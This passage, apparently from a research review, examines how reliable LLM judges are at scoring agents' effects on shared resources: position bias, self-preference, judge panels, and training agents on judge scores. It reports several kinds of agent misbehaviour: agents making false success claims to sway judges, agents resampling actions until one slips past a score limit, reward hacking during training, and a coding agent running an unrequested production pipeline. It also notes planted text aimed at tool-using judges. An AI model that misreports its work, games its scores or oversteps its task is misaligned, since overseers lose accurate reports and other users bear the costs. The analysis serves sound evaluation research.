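Setia and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the two verdicts separate and looking more closely when they disagree. On OS-Harm, the two judges agreed on 84% of the recordings and were wrong on 15% of those, compared with a 20% error rate from accepting the union of their verdicts on every recording. A developer could send the 16% on which they disagreed to a person. In the API example, one judge would read the retrying assistant's log, and another would read the provider's usage records and the other assistants' logs without seeing the retrying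 assistant's explanation.

### Costs and new errors

A judge that investigates is slow. On OS-Harm, the DeepSeek state judge took about two and a half minutes per recording and cost 3.6 cents, while the combined judge took a minute and a half and cost 2.1 cents. With GPT-4.1, the two judges cost 51 and 27 cents. These costs are reasonable for an audit, but an agent that scored three possible retries one after another with the DeepSeek state judge would spend over seven minutes deciding how to do a ten-minute task.

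A judge's checks can also use up some of the shared resource being checked. The state judge made about 24 tool calls per recording, including those for planning and reporting. If a judge sent 24 queries to the shared API, it would use 40% of one minute's capacity. The judge can avoid this by reading the provider's logs, if the provider makes them available.

More evidence also brought more false alarms. The state judge flagged 14 of 86 harmless OS-Harm recordings, while the trajectory judge flagged 6. Using both judges caught six more harms than the trajectory judge alone but also raised nine more false alarms. In the browser, the state judge raised no false alarms but gave no verdict on 26 of the 53 harmless cases. A system that treated "no verdict" as harm would have flagged about half of them.

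A judge with tools can also retrieve text that someone planted to manipulate it. Setia and colleagues warn the judge in its prompt to treat whatever it retrieves as evidence and never as an instruction. This warning is a weak safeguard, particularly when the agents under review can write to the files the judge will read.

You et al. also found that judges that run their own checks improved results unevenly on human-preference benchmarks. Those benchmarks may not reward finding missing evidence, so the results don't establish how useful such checks are for judging externalities.

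To limit these costs, Setia and colleagues suggest running the judge once over a set of tasks, finding which harms the existing scripts miss, and writing new scripts to catch them. The scripts that came with the command-line tasks caught only 8 of the 44 harms, largely because the researchers had deliberately changed details such as the folder or filename that a script checked. The paper acknowledges that a script comparing the whole system before and after would be harder to evade. For a rate limit, a script that reads every assistant's request count would do most of the checking.

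### Resource use in long logs

Those records may be unavailable, which leaves the judge with the actor's log. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, tested a criterion that sounds close to group impact: whether a coding agent had exhausted the resources of its environment. The prompt gives examples such as endless loops, very large files and repeating a failing command without changing approach. Judges received the task and the agent's full log. Three people labeled 200 logs on this criterion and three others, with the majority deciding. Each cell below gives raw agreement between the judge and the people, followed by Cohen's kappa:

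| Criterion | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the right files | 96.5%, 0.85 | 85.0%, 0.08 | 85.0%, −0.01 |
| Following instructions | 72.0%, 0.37 | 68.5%, −0.12 | 70.5%, −0.03 |
| Leaving the environment intact | 92.5%, −0.01 | 98.0%, −0.01 | 74.0%, −0.01 |
| Not exhausting resources | 93.5%, −0.02 | 98.0%, −0.01 | 48.0%, 0.01 |

On resource exhaustion, Gemini agreed with the human raters on 187 of the 200 logs, yet its kappa was slightly negative. With only 13 disagreements, even one log flagged by both would have made kappa positive, so all 187 agreements must have been on logs that neither flagged.

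Do and colleagues attribute the low kappas mainly to how rare violations were. That is fair, since the sample has too few violations to test whether a judge detects them, but for the same reason the 93.5% isn't evidence that the judge can. The paper still uses Gemini to measure how often agents exhaust resources, and I would not rely on the 35% rate it reports for GPT-5 in one agent framework on code-writing tasks.

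The disagreements were concentrated in exceptionally long logs, and the researchers suspect that judges lose track of cumulative use. This is a serious problem for shared resources, where one request does little harm but 500 might do a lot. A script could count the requests and give the judge the total, although the study didn't test this. Gemini did best on reading the right files, where the prompt supplied a list to check against, but the other two judges did poorly even with that list.

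The labelers worked from the same logs, so they couldn't see other agents' shortages either. They marked ambiguous cases as harmless. The criterion also compares an agent's use with what its own task required, so a wasteful job on an idle machine counts as exhaustion even if it harms nobody, while modest use of a machine that is already full doesn't count, although it may stop another agent's job.

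### When an agent says it left resources free

Suppose the retrying assistant ends its report with "I stayed within my share and left the rest of the quota free." That claim is false, but it is the only statement in the log about the other assistants.

Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, studied judges that accept such statements. *Over-crediting* means passing a failed trajectory as a success, often because it reads well. Qwen2.5-7B, a small and now old model, served as both agent and judge in customer-service tasks, and the final state of a database determined which trajectories had succeeded. Of 62 test trajectories, 52 had failed. With a generic rubric, the judge passed 9 of the 52 failures and only 2 of the 10 successes, so it could barely distinguish failures from successes.

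The model then revised the rubric after seeing which trajectories it had misjudged in a separate training set. The new rubric passed 6 failures and as many successes as the old one. Over-crediting fell by a third, though the paper describes the drop as about half. The difference in accuracy between the two rubrics wasn't statistically significant.

The three failures that only the revised rubric caught are a good guide to what a judge should check. In the first, the agent described the savings from downgrading some flights but never downgraded them. In the second, it told a customer that a certificate was available immediately without verifying the order. In the third, the booking tool returned an error because the payment amount didn't add up, and the agent reported a successful booking.

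Similarly, the judge can check the claim about the quota by looking for the call that released it and reading the result. That would expose an agent that never made the call or ignored an error, but not one that released the quota and forgot a background process that kept sending requests, because only the provider's counter would show those requests.

Even a truthful report can affect the verdict. Setia and colleagues had agents run the same harmful commands under differently worded instructions. When the instructions asked for a short confirmation that the operation had completed, the trajectory judge caught the harm in 4 of 6 runs. With an added statement that every instruction was authorized, it caught 1 of 6. The state judge caught all 6 in both conditions. With so few runs, the drop may be due to chance, but such a statement could still sway a judge. For example, an agent might truthfully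 write that its operator approved the extra requests, even though the approval doesn't shorten anyone's wait.

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges score more accurately when they have a correct answer to compare with. It used 3,808 tasks in which a model had to plan a sequence of tool calls. A program scored each plan on its choice of tools, their inputs, their order and how much of the request it covered. Six judges scored the same plans, once with a correct reference plan and once without. The study measured *alignment*, which is 100% if a judge's scores match the program's exactly and falls as the average distance between them grows.

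On average, the reference lowered alignment by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but raised it for QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS-120B. The paper finds that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro marked plans down for calling tools in a different order from the reference, even when the order made no practical difference. A judge of resource use could make the same mistake. If the reference shows requests spread evenly over ten minutes, the judge may penalize an agent that sent the same number at a quiet time and delayed nobody.

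In another test, the researchers gave Gemini a reference from a different task. Its alignment on the medium and hard requests was the same as with the correct reference, and almost six points lower than with none. The researchers interpret this as anchoring, meaning that the judge follows the reference instead of evaluating the plan independently. I'm not convinced, because most of the plans were good, and a judge that followed the wrong reference would have failed nearly all of them. It seems more likely that having a reference made Gemini stricter, whatever the reference contained.

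The paper reports that without a reference, all the judges reached a similar ceiling of 77% to 82% alignment on hard requests, but its detailed results range from 69% to 85%, depending on which model wrote the plans. For plans by any one model, the six judges were within about four points of each other. The choice of judge may have mattered so little because the prompt made full marks the default score. A judge that gave every plan full marks would have an alignment equal to the plans' average quality.

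Changing the default to half marks raised alignment by 4.1 and 5.6 points for the two weakest planning models, and by at most one point for the others. A group-impact rubric that defaults to "no harm" can lead to the same over-crediting. Under that default, the assistant's claim about the quota would earn a perfect score if nothing in the log confirmed or contradicted it. "Cannot tell" is a better default until someone has read the provider's counter.

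## Reliability and bias of the scores

A developer has four things to check: whether a judge repeats its verdicts, whether other judges reach the same ones, whether people do, and whether the verdicts are correct. A judge can pass the first three checks and fail the last. For example, a judge might score the retrying assistant's burst of requests as harmless and repeat that score when run again. A second judge and a person who reads the log might agree, even though the other four assistants finish two minutes late.

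The studies below tested judges on related tasks, such as comparing chatbot answers or rating how badly a coding agent had behaved. None of them scored an action's effects on other agents or shared resources.

### Judges that repeat their mistakes

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges, from the small Qwen 3 8B to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on pairs of chatbot answers. They measured *test-retest reliability*, which is how well a judge agrees with itself when it sees the same items again, and *position bias*, which is a preference for whichever answer comes first (or second). To measure position bias, they showed each judge every pair in both orders, so a fair judge would pick the first answer half the time. The bias is how far the judge's actual share of first-answer picks is from one half.

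Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability in the study, at 0.992 out of 1, and also the largest position bias, at 0.192. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988 and 0.125. These biases are larger than they look. If a judge always picks a winner, the share of first-place wins is

P(first wins) = 1/2 + (f₁ − f₂)/2

where f₁ is the share of pairs in which the first answer wins in both orders, and f₂ is the same share for the second answer. A bias of 0.192 therefore means that the order decided the verdict in at least 38% of pairs. For Gemini 2.5 Flash it was at least 25%.

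Several newer judges had much less position bias. Claude Opus 4.6 was at 0.004, although GPT-5.4 was still at 0.083 and DeepSeek V3.2 at 0.094. The researchers turned reasoning off where they could, so these models may do better in normal use. Order can still change verdicts when the bias is near zero, because reversals in favor of the first answer can cancel reversals in favor of the second. The median share of verdicts that changed with the order was 9% on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers compared by human experts, and 17% on the harder JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. For Llama 3.3 70B, the share was 8% on MT-Bench and 25% on JudgeBench.

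An agent that asks a judge to choose among "retry now", "wait thirty seconds" and "ask for less data" should ask more than once and vary the order of the options, which has six possible arrangements, because the order can affect the judge's choice. Scoring each option in a separate call avoids this problem, though the order of the criteria can still affect the scores.

The reliability figures also come from runs at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output. Norman and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges repeated more than 95% of their verdicts at temperature 0 but as few as 70% at temperature 1. Testing a judge at one temperature therefore doesn't establish how reliable it will be at another.

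### What changes when the judge changes

Two judges can rank actions in nearly the same order and still give them different scores. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that help a user over several simulated days without waiting for requests. Qwen 3.8-27B and Gemini 3.8-Flash both judged all 2,070 runs. On two measures of the quality of the agents' work, the judges' rank correlations were 0.92 and 0.89, but Gemini's scores averaged about 0.17 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap also averaged 0.17 when its direction was ignored, so Gemini must have given the higher score in practically every run.

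An offset like this matters mainly for fixed limits, such as a provider's rule that blocks every action scoring below 0.4. It would also distort the results if a company scored some agents with Qwen and others with Gemini.

The two judges did worse on the question closest to shared resources. In each scenario, two of the user's tasks competed for limited time, attention or some other resource, and the agent was supposed to handle the urgent one and explicitly put off the other. The judges gave the same verdict on 89.7% of runs, but kappa was only 0.44. Qwen credited 12.5% of runs and Gemini 7.9%, so only about 5% of runs received credit from both. That is a third of the runs that at least one judge credited.

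The judges' disagreements seem to reflect two separate problems. When asked whether the agent had put the urgent task first, Gemini answered yes 57% of the time and Qwen 31%, and Gemini gave the yes in almost every disagreement. This is a difference in strictness that a clearer definition might fix. When asked whether the agent had put off the other task, Qwen alone answered yes in about 7% of runs and Gemini alone in about 3%. Because these disagreements run in both directions, making one judge stricter can't fix them.

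Severity ratings vary even more on individual cases. For Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), 16 models rated 2,904 records of coding agents from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic and irreversible). The researchers had planted failures in real coding sessions, such as leaked passwords or deletions that nobody had authorized. They published the scores for two examples:

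| Judge | Unrequested production run | Public website token |
|---|---|---|
| Reference score | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |

In the first example, a user asked the agent only to fix a bug and write tests. The agent ran the whole production pipeline, which changed live data in ways that were hard to reverse and ran up API costs. In the second, the agent saved a website token to a configuration file and correctly noted that such tokens are public by design. GPT-5.4 Nano scored the second example 8.

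Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored both actions 2 and GPT-5.5 scored both 7, so neither model's scores separated the serious incident from the trivial one. If a system blocked every action scoring 7 or higher, GPT-5.5's scores would block both actions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's would block only the serious one, and those of the three Claude models would block neither. Apollo Research picked these cases to illustrate disagreement, and the typical case was easier. Over the whole set, the best single judge, Claude Opus 4.8, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the reference scores.

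Sonnet 4.6 justified the 2 by noting that the bug fix was correct, the pipeline had finished without errors and the system was internal. These reasons are worrying for group impact, because internal systems are where other agents are likely to be working. Apollo Research reported that Claude models often identified a violation correctly and then discounted it, particularly in local or internal development work or when the action was still only a plan. The last condition always applies to a judge that scores actions before the agent takes them.

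### A result that depended on the judge

Such disagreement can change an experiment's findings. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested agents that represent one person in dealings with another, for example by selling a car without revealing the seller's lowest price. They count a run as harmful if the agent fails the person it represents by leaking a secret, giving in to pressure or refusing that person's reasonable requests. This definition of harm is narrower than an externality. Revealing the seller's lowest price counts as harm, although it benefits the buyer.

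Three judges agreed perfectly about which of 60 runs by leading models were harmful, but the researchers had chosen clear passes and clear failures, which are easier to agree on. They also trained a small open model (8 billion parameters) to imitate a larger one that had detailed instructions about loyalty. Two judges, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku, agreed moderately on the small model's runs before this training (kappa 0.42) and hardly at all afterward (0.08).

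Here is the average number of failures in 108 runs, over five repeats. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the training had no effect:

| Measure | Before training | After training | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs according to GPT-5-mini | 47.8 | 39.2 | 0.011 |
| Harmful runs according to Claude Haiku | 42.6 | 41.4 | 0.75 |
| Runs with a leak found by text search | 15.8 | 13.8 | 0.53 |

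All three measures fell, but only GPT-5-mini's verdicts give good evidence that the training reduced harm. The result would have looked like a clear success with GPT-5-mini as the only judge and like no clear effect with only Claude Haiku. Li and Shi report both judges' results and qualify their claim accordingly.

The two judges' totals after training are also close, at 39.2 and 41.4, but the judges may have mostly disagreed about which runs were harmful. If the kappa of 0.08 applies to the same runs, both judges flagged only about 17 of the same runs, when chance alone would produce about 15. A developer comparing two group-impact judges should therefore compare their verdicts action by action, and should choose the main judge before seeing which one makes the new system look better.

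### Agreement with people

The usual way to decide which judge to trust is to compare both with people. On MT-Bench, the 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity* matched the human verdict on 79% to 85% of pairs, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. The paper blames the gap on agreement by chance, which explains only part of it. There are three possible verdicts, since people could also call a tie. If all three are equally common, chance agreement is one third, and a raw agreement of 85% gives a kappa of

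(0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.78

The rest of the gap probably comes from pairs that people called ties, which the raw figure leaves out and kappa includes. With chance agreement of one third, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to agreement on only about 65% of all pairs. So the judges probably often picked a winner where people saw no difference.

Many actions have no effect on anyone else and should be scored as ties on group impact. A judge that finds a difference in these cases will penalize harmless actions. A developer who measures the judge's agreement with people only on actions they called helpful or harmful will miss this error.

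How the people rate matters too. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 4,335 tasks that force an agent to favor one of two conflicting values. A judge scores the agent's conduct on each criterion as 0, 1 or 2, using a description of the behavior that fits each score. In the validation studies, psychologists first practiced on a separate batch, then generally rated without knowing which model had produced the material or what the automatic scores were. Hiding the scores prevents the common mistake of agreeing with the judge's answer because it looks reasonable.

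For the tasks and environments, Dong and colleagues measured the reliability of the average of three psychologists' ratings, which is higher than that of a single rating. If one rater has a reliability of r, the average of three has 3r / (1 + 2r), so 0.50 for one person becomes 0.75 for the average. A report that a judge "agrees with people" should specify whether that means one person or the average of several. The benchmark's judge must also give a 0, 1 or 2 even if the relevant choice never came up, so a person and a judge could both answer 0 when one means "the agent didn't do this" and the other means "the agent never had the chance".

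Judges' scores may also reflect different priorities than people's would. Oh and colleagues had their two judges rate how much a user would trust each agent. These ratings correlated closely with task success (0.70). Claude Opus 5 received 4.60 out of 5 for technical competence, although it chose the right degree of independence on only 52.4% of tasks. On the others, it might, for example, have made a change without asking a user who wanted to approve it first.

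Thirty people who read similar histories were much less forgiving. Their trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale when an agent overstepped, even though the result was correct, and rose by only 1.27 when it behaved properly again. They accepted correct help only 26.7% of the time if it competed for resources with tasks already under way, but 97.8% of the time if the agent did the work overnight, even when the result needed correcting.

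The comparison is indirect because the people and the judges rated different material, and the researchers had written the histories that people rated to isolate the overstepping. Still, the two judges' average trust ratings had a rank correlation of 0.86, so two judges can agree closely and both overlook something that people mind. A group-impact judge with the same tendency would excuse an agent for taking another agent's share because the job turned out well, much as Sonnet 4.6 excused the production run.

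### Whether the verdicts are correct

Agreement with people isn't always the right standard for a judge, because human raters can miss the same harm. JudgeBench tests whether judges find the correct answer, and it separated them far more sharply than MT-Bench, which tests whether they match people's preferences. Kappa on JudgeBench ranged from 0.27 for Mixtral 8x22B to 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench. Because externalities are a matter of fact, a developer who chose a group-impact judge for its agreement with human raters could similarly end up with one that often gets them wrong.

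Apollo Research's reference scores fall somewhere between these two standards. Several models produced them in stages and were told which failure the researchers had planted. The researchers checked 100 of the scores by hand, and 99 matched their intuitions. The reference is probably good, but because it comes from models, a judge can score well by sharing their tendencies. The rank correlation between Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 was 0.93, higher than any judge's correlation with the reference. It's hard to know whether the two judges made the same errors or were right where the reference was wrong.

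### Judges with different ideas of who deserves help

Some disagreements between models come from different moral norms rather than from mistakes. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* gave 21 models 43,200 short stories in which one person either helped another or refused. The models had to label the first person good or bad, given whether they had previously considered the recipient good or bad. All except an old Llama 2 model agreed that helping a good recipient is good and refusing is bad, but the models disagreed about how to judge people who helped or refused a bad recipient.

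Suppose an assistant that hogged the API yesterday needs 20 more requests to finish its task today, and another assistant has 20 to spare. The researchers compared the models' answers with four norms from the study of reputation, which would judge the second assistant as follows. The last column shows how much cooperation each norm produced in a simulated population of 100, where helping cost 1 and was worth 5 to the recipient:

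| Norm | Giving the requests | Refusing | Cooperation (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image Score | Good | Bad | 0.51 |
| Simple Standing | Good | Good | 0.75 |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 0.24 |
| Stern Judging | Bad | Good | 0.96 |

Most models mixed Image Score and Simple Standing, and newer and larger versions tended to move toward Simple Standing. Llama 3.3 70B was close to Stern Judging, while Gemini 1.5 Pro and Grok 2 followed no consistent rule. These models are old, so current ones may follow different norms. The differences between models matter more because changing the judge can change the sign of a score.

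The formula for an externality does not include the recipient's reputation. If spare requests would otherwise go unused, giving them away helps the recipient by the same amount regardless of its past behavior. A judge that follows Shunning or Stern Judging would still give this harmless gift a negative score if the recipient had a bad reputation, and that score would look the same as an estimate of damage.

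Such a judge may be useful, because refusing to help an agent that hogs the API may teach its owner to behave, which would benefit everyone later. The simulation supports this argument, since Stern Judging produced the most cooperation, but that result assumes that everyone shares the same opinion of everyone else. When observers kept their own opinions, cooperation under Llama 3.3 70B's norm fell almost to zero. A refusal that one observer considers justified then looks like an offense to another, who refuses in turn. Agents from different owners also keep their own opinions, since each has its own judge and records.

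It seems safer to ask the judge only about an action's effect and to put any penalties for past behavior in a separate rule that people can inspect. The judge then doesn't need to know the agent's reputation, and it may not need the agent's name either. Nearly all the models judged people partly by the gender and cultural background that their names suggested, and even more by the setting of the story. Whether an agent's product name or job title has a similar effect is unknown, but replacing it with "agent 3" has no downside.

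A model's judgments of short stories may also not predict how it judges long logs. In *Agent-ValueBench*, GPT-5.4 showed different priorities when it answered multiple-choice questions about values than when it faced the same conflicts as an agent with tools. The study did not examine judging, but its result is a reason to test a judge on the kind of record it will read.

### Agents that score themselves

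Mumcu and Yilmaz's rule allows the agent's own model to score the agent's candidate actions. This *self-scoring* takes little compute, and the model already has the task context, but it carries two risks.

*Self-preference* is a model's tendency to rate its own output too highly. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that models could often tell their own writing from that of others and gave it higher scores. If a model gave all of its own options the same bonus, its choice among them wouldn't change, but a fixed option that a developer added, such as "wait thirty seconds", would be at a disadvantage.

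Suppose the social weight λ is 0.5. The agent's own idea, "retry now", should score 0.9 privately and 0.4 for the group, for a total of 0.65. The developer's option, "wait thirty seconds", should score 0.5 and 0.9, for a total of 0.70, so the agent should wait. If self-preference raises the group score of "retry now" by 0.15, its total becomes 0.725 and the agent retries, even though the developer added the safe option for exactly this case.

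The second risk is that the model overlooks the same harm twice. An assistant without information about the provider's throttling treats immediate retries as harmless, both when it proposes them and when it scores them. Giving it the provider's rules would help, and using a different model that already has this information might too, but asking the same model again in a separate conversation would not.

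Researchers often use a model to judge its own work or that of a close relative. GPT-5-mini was both the main judge and one of the 13 models that Li and Shi compared. It found harm in 53.6% of its own runs and 71.1% of GPT-5's, mostly because both refused reasonable requests. These results were among the worst in the study, so they don't suggest that the judge favored its family, though a neutral judge might have been even harsher. In the study by Oh and colleagues, a Qwen judge scored Qwen agents and a Gemini judge scored agents built on Gemma, another Google model. The researchers hid the agents' identities from the judges, but the agents' style was still visible.

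Nobody appears to have measured how accurately a model scores the externalities of its own actions. The congestion game would make a good first test because moving from 4 units to 8 has a known externality of −5.12. Researchers could ask both the model that proposed the move and a different model to estimate that externality. They could also tell half of the judges that the proposal was their own, whether or not it was. This would separate bias toward a model's own proposals from a shared gap in knowledge.

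### Victims a judge might overlook

Judges may underrate harm that is spread thinly over many agents, that comes late, or that falls on someone the prompt doesn't name. These are hypotheses, since none of the studies of judges described here varied one of these features while keeping the size of the harm the same.

Judges could either underestimate or overestimate harm that is spread thinly across many agents. Suppose an action reduces the payoff of each of 50 agents by 2%, for a total loss equal to one agent's entire payoff. A judge that considers 2% negligible would report no harm. A judge that applied the illustrative rubric literally would score the effect on each agent as −1. Converting each −1 into a typical loss of 5% would then give a total of 250% of one agent's payoff, two and a half times the true figure.

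There is some indirect evidence on whether judges discount late harm or harm to unnamed victims. Claude models discounted violations that were still being planned, but a plan can do its damage within seconds, so this doesn't show that they discount late harm. In Rehm's fishery, agents were far more willing to remove a member when the preview didn't show who it would be. However, they were voting on a law, and an agent can estimate a law's harm correctly and still vote for it.

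Researchers could easily build a direct test from the same congestion game. They would keep the total loss at 5.12 points and vary whether one agent loses all of it, four lose 1.28 each, or sixteen lose 0.32 each. They could also vary whether the loss comes now or ten rounds later, and whether the victims have names. If a judge had none of these biases, its estimate of the total loss would be the same in every version.

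### Panels of judges

If one judge can be this wrong, averaging several is an obvious remedy. How well it works depends on whether they make the same mistakes. If k judges have errors of the same typical size σ, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of their average is

σ · √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

The reduction compared with a single judge is then:

| Correlation between errors | 2 judges | 3 judges | 10 judges |
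|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | 42% | 68% |
| 0.30 | 19% | 27% | 39% |
| 0.78 | 6% | 8% | 10% |

Apollo Research measured correlations of up to 0.78 between the errors of Claude models and 0.76 between those of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. At 0.78, even an unlimited number of judges would reduce the error by only 12%. Gemini models' errors showed no comparable correlation. The formula also covers only the variation in the errors. If every judge scores harm two points too low on average, the panel's scores will also be two points too low on average.

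Combining different judges reduced the error slightly. The best single judges were off by about 0.9 points on the ten-point scale. The best pair, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, was off by 0.85, and adding Gemini 2.5 Pro reduced this to 0.82. Apollo Research picked the best combinations using the same data it measured them on, so the true gains are probably smaller. Asking one model several times helped less than asking different models.

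In the two examples from the coding records, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 average 4.5 on both the serious case and the trivial one, so their average doesn't distinguish the two. All seven judges in the table average 5.6 on the serious case and 3.1 on the trivial one, which is the right order. But all seven scored the production run below the reference of 8, so no average of their scores could have reached it. Using a panel of judges also can't make up for missing evidence.

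Panels can also be expensive. Apollo Research reported that a panel of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 cost 89 cents per record, compared with 4.4 cents for a pair of small models, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Nano. It found that two cheap models often did better than one expensive one.

Letting the judges discuss a case before they score it may make the scores worse. *Judging with Many Minds* (2025) found that debate between judges sharply amplified their biases after the first round, and that the biases stayed high in later rounds. The biases grew less when a separate model reviewed the judges' verdicts instead. Discussion can also change the standard that models apply. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) tested six models on moral dilemmas, alone and in groups of two or three. After discussion, the models found it more acceptable to harm one person directly for the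 benefit of others. A panel that shifted in this way might approve an action because the group gains overall, even though it ruins one agent's task. A separate limit on the largest single loss is meant to catch such cases.

Judges on a panel should therefore score independently, and the developer should keep the individual scores as well as the average. Scores ranged from 2 to 7 for the production run and from 1 to 8 for the website token, so human review of every case with a spread of at least five points would have included both. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 both gave the production run a 5 and the website token a 3, so with a panel of only those two models, neither case would have gone to a person.

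## Selecting and training agents on the score

An agent that picks the candidate action with the highest score tends to pick one whose score is too high. Suppose five candidates have the same private score and the same true effect on others, and the judge's errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. The winner's score will be too high by about 0.12 on average. This error grows with the number of candidates, because each one adds another chance of a large overestimate.

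The choice itself does no damage here, since all the candidates are equally good. The trouble starts when somebody relies on the winning score. Suppose the true group-impact score of every candidate is 0.3 and a provider blocks anything that scores below 0.4:

| Candidates | Average error in the winner's score | Chance that at least one passes the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.06 | 29% |
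| 5 | 0.12 | 58% |
| 20 | 0.19 | 97% |

An agent that keeps proposing actions until one passes will therefore almost always get past the limit.

This kind of noise has simple remedies. Scoring the winner again gives an estimate that is right on average, as long as the new error is independent of the old one. Averaging four independent scores per candidate halves the typical error. Even a single round of scoring is better than choosing at random. If one of five actions is truly better than the rest by 0.1, a single round picks it 49% of the time, compared with 20% for a random choice.

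A persistent bias is worse than random error because scoring everything again with the same judge doesn't remove it. Suppose the judge adds 0.5 to any action that comes with a claim to have left the quota free, and one in ten of the agent's candidates includes such a claim. The chance that at least one candidate includes it is 41% with five candidates and 88% with twenty. When one does, a candidate with the claim will nearly always win.

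### How training uses the scores

Selection leaves the model as it was, so the claim stays in one candidate out of ten. Training can make it more common. A typical training loop has four steps:

1. The agent attempts a task, often several times.
2. The judge scores each action or each whole attempt.
3. The training program turns the scores into rewards, usually by comparing them with an average.
4. The program adjusts the model's weights so that actions with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

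The *policy* is the model's current tendency to choose each action, and the loop updates it hundreds or thousands of times. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the judge's score as a sum:

judge's score = true reward + bias + noise

Noise in the score favors different actions in different rounds and much of it therefore cancels out, whereas bias pushes the policy in the same direction every time. *Reward hacking* occurs when training increases the bias term instead of the true reward.

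### A coach for a team of agents

MAPPA is the method closest to training agents on judged actions in a group. *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards* (Li, Ren and Yan, 2026) tested it on teams of three small models. A larger model, the coach, scores every action from 0 to 10. The coach sees the agent's role, its input, its action, and any tool output or error messages. Each agent then learns from the scores of its own actions.

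In the first test, one agent drafted a solution to a competition math problem, the second could run code, and the third gave the answer. With Qwen3-4B models, accuracy rose from 49.2% to 66.7% on 30 problems from the AIME competition and from 78.1% to 85.9% on 32 easier AMC problems. With 1.5-billion-parameter models, it rose from 24.2% to 29.2% on AIME and from 60.9% to 78.1% on AMC. The true gains are probably smaller, because these figures come from single training runs and the researchers used the test problems to choose the best checkpoint.

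The second test was a data-science pipeline in which one agent prepared the data, another trained a predictive model and a third produced the predictions. Success on six held-out tasks rose from 50.0% (12 of 24 runs) to 66.7% (16 of 24) halfway through training, then fell to 58.3% (14 of 24).

The later decline came entirely from classification tasks, which involve predicting a category. Success on regression tasks, which involve predicting a number, stayed at its peak. The coach had scored regression work 0.5 to 1.8 points higher throughout. Li and colleagues hypothesize that the agents learned to exploit this preference, but in their post about the method, *How to train any multiagent systems end-to-end from AI feedback*, they assert that the agents "figured this out". The evidence is too weak to support that assertion, because classification success fell by two runs out of 16 and the coach's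 preference narrowed for one of the three agents. Regression runs also succeeded more often before any training, so they may have deserved some of their higher scores.

The preference for regression tasks could still do harm, because MAPPA compares each reward with the average over all the tasks in a batch. If regression scores are generally high, mediocre regression work looks better than average and good classification work looks worse. A group-impact judge could cause the same problem by giving low scores to all actions taken while an API is busy. Training would then discourage whatever the agents did at those times, including waiting their turn.

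Comparing only attempts that start from the same situation would avoid this. Li and colleagues rejected that approach because each agent's input depends on what the earlier agents produced, so two attempts at the same task soon lead to different situations. A developer could start several attempts from the same saved state, but the extra runs would take more compute.

MAPPA scores an agent's contribution to a team task, not harm to outsiders. When one agent fails because an earlier agent didn't save a file, the coach gives the low score to the earlier agent, which is close to scoring an externality. But a team that used up the quota of an API that other teams depended on could still get full marks for good predictions.

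### Rankings from each agent's viewpoint

A judge that gives numerical scores has to use its scale consistently over thousands of actions. In *Speaking the Language of Teamwork*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked a language model only for rankings. The agents they trained acted in simple simulated worlds and were not language models. In one world, a rescuer had to heal victims while a teammate cleared rubble, some of which blocked the way to a victim. Clearing that rubble first is a clear case of helping another agent succeed.

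If one agent does something useful while its teammate does something harmful, a single ranking of the overall situation can't give credit to one and blame to the other. The method therefore describes the situation once from each agent's viewpoint, labeling that agent "ego" and the others "teammate". The language model decides whether the ego agent's action made things better or worse for the team. From many such rankings, the method learns a *potential function* σ, which gives each situation a number. The probability that situation s′ ranks above situation s is

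P(s′ above s) = 1 / (1 + e^−(σ(s′) − σ(s)))

and the agent's reward for moving from s to s′ is σ(s′) − σ(s).

Inconsistent rankings shrink this reward. If the language model prefers s′ in a share p of its answers about one pair, the best fit for that pair is

σ(s′) − σ(s) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The reward is 2.2 at p = 0.9, 0.4 at p = 0.6, and zero at p = 0.5. A model whose probabilities stay near 0.5 therefore has almost no effect on the agent's training, which is better than training the agent on random rewards. But a model that is consistently wrong produces a large reward for the wrong action.

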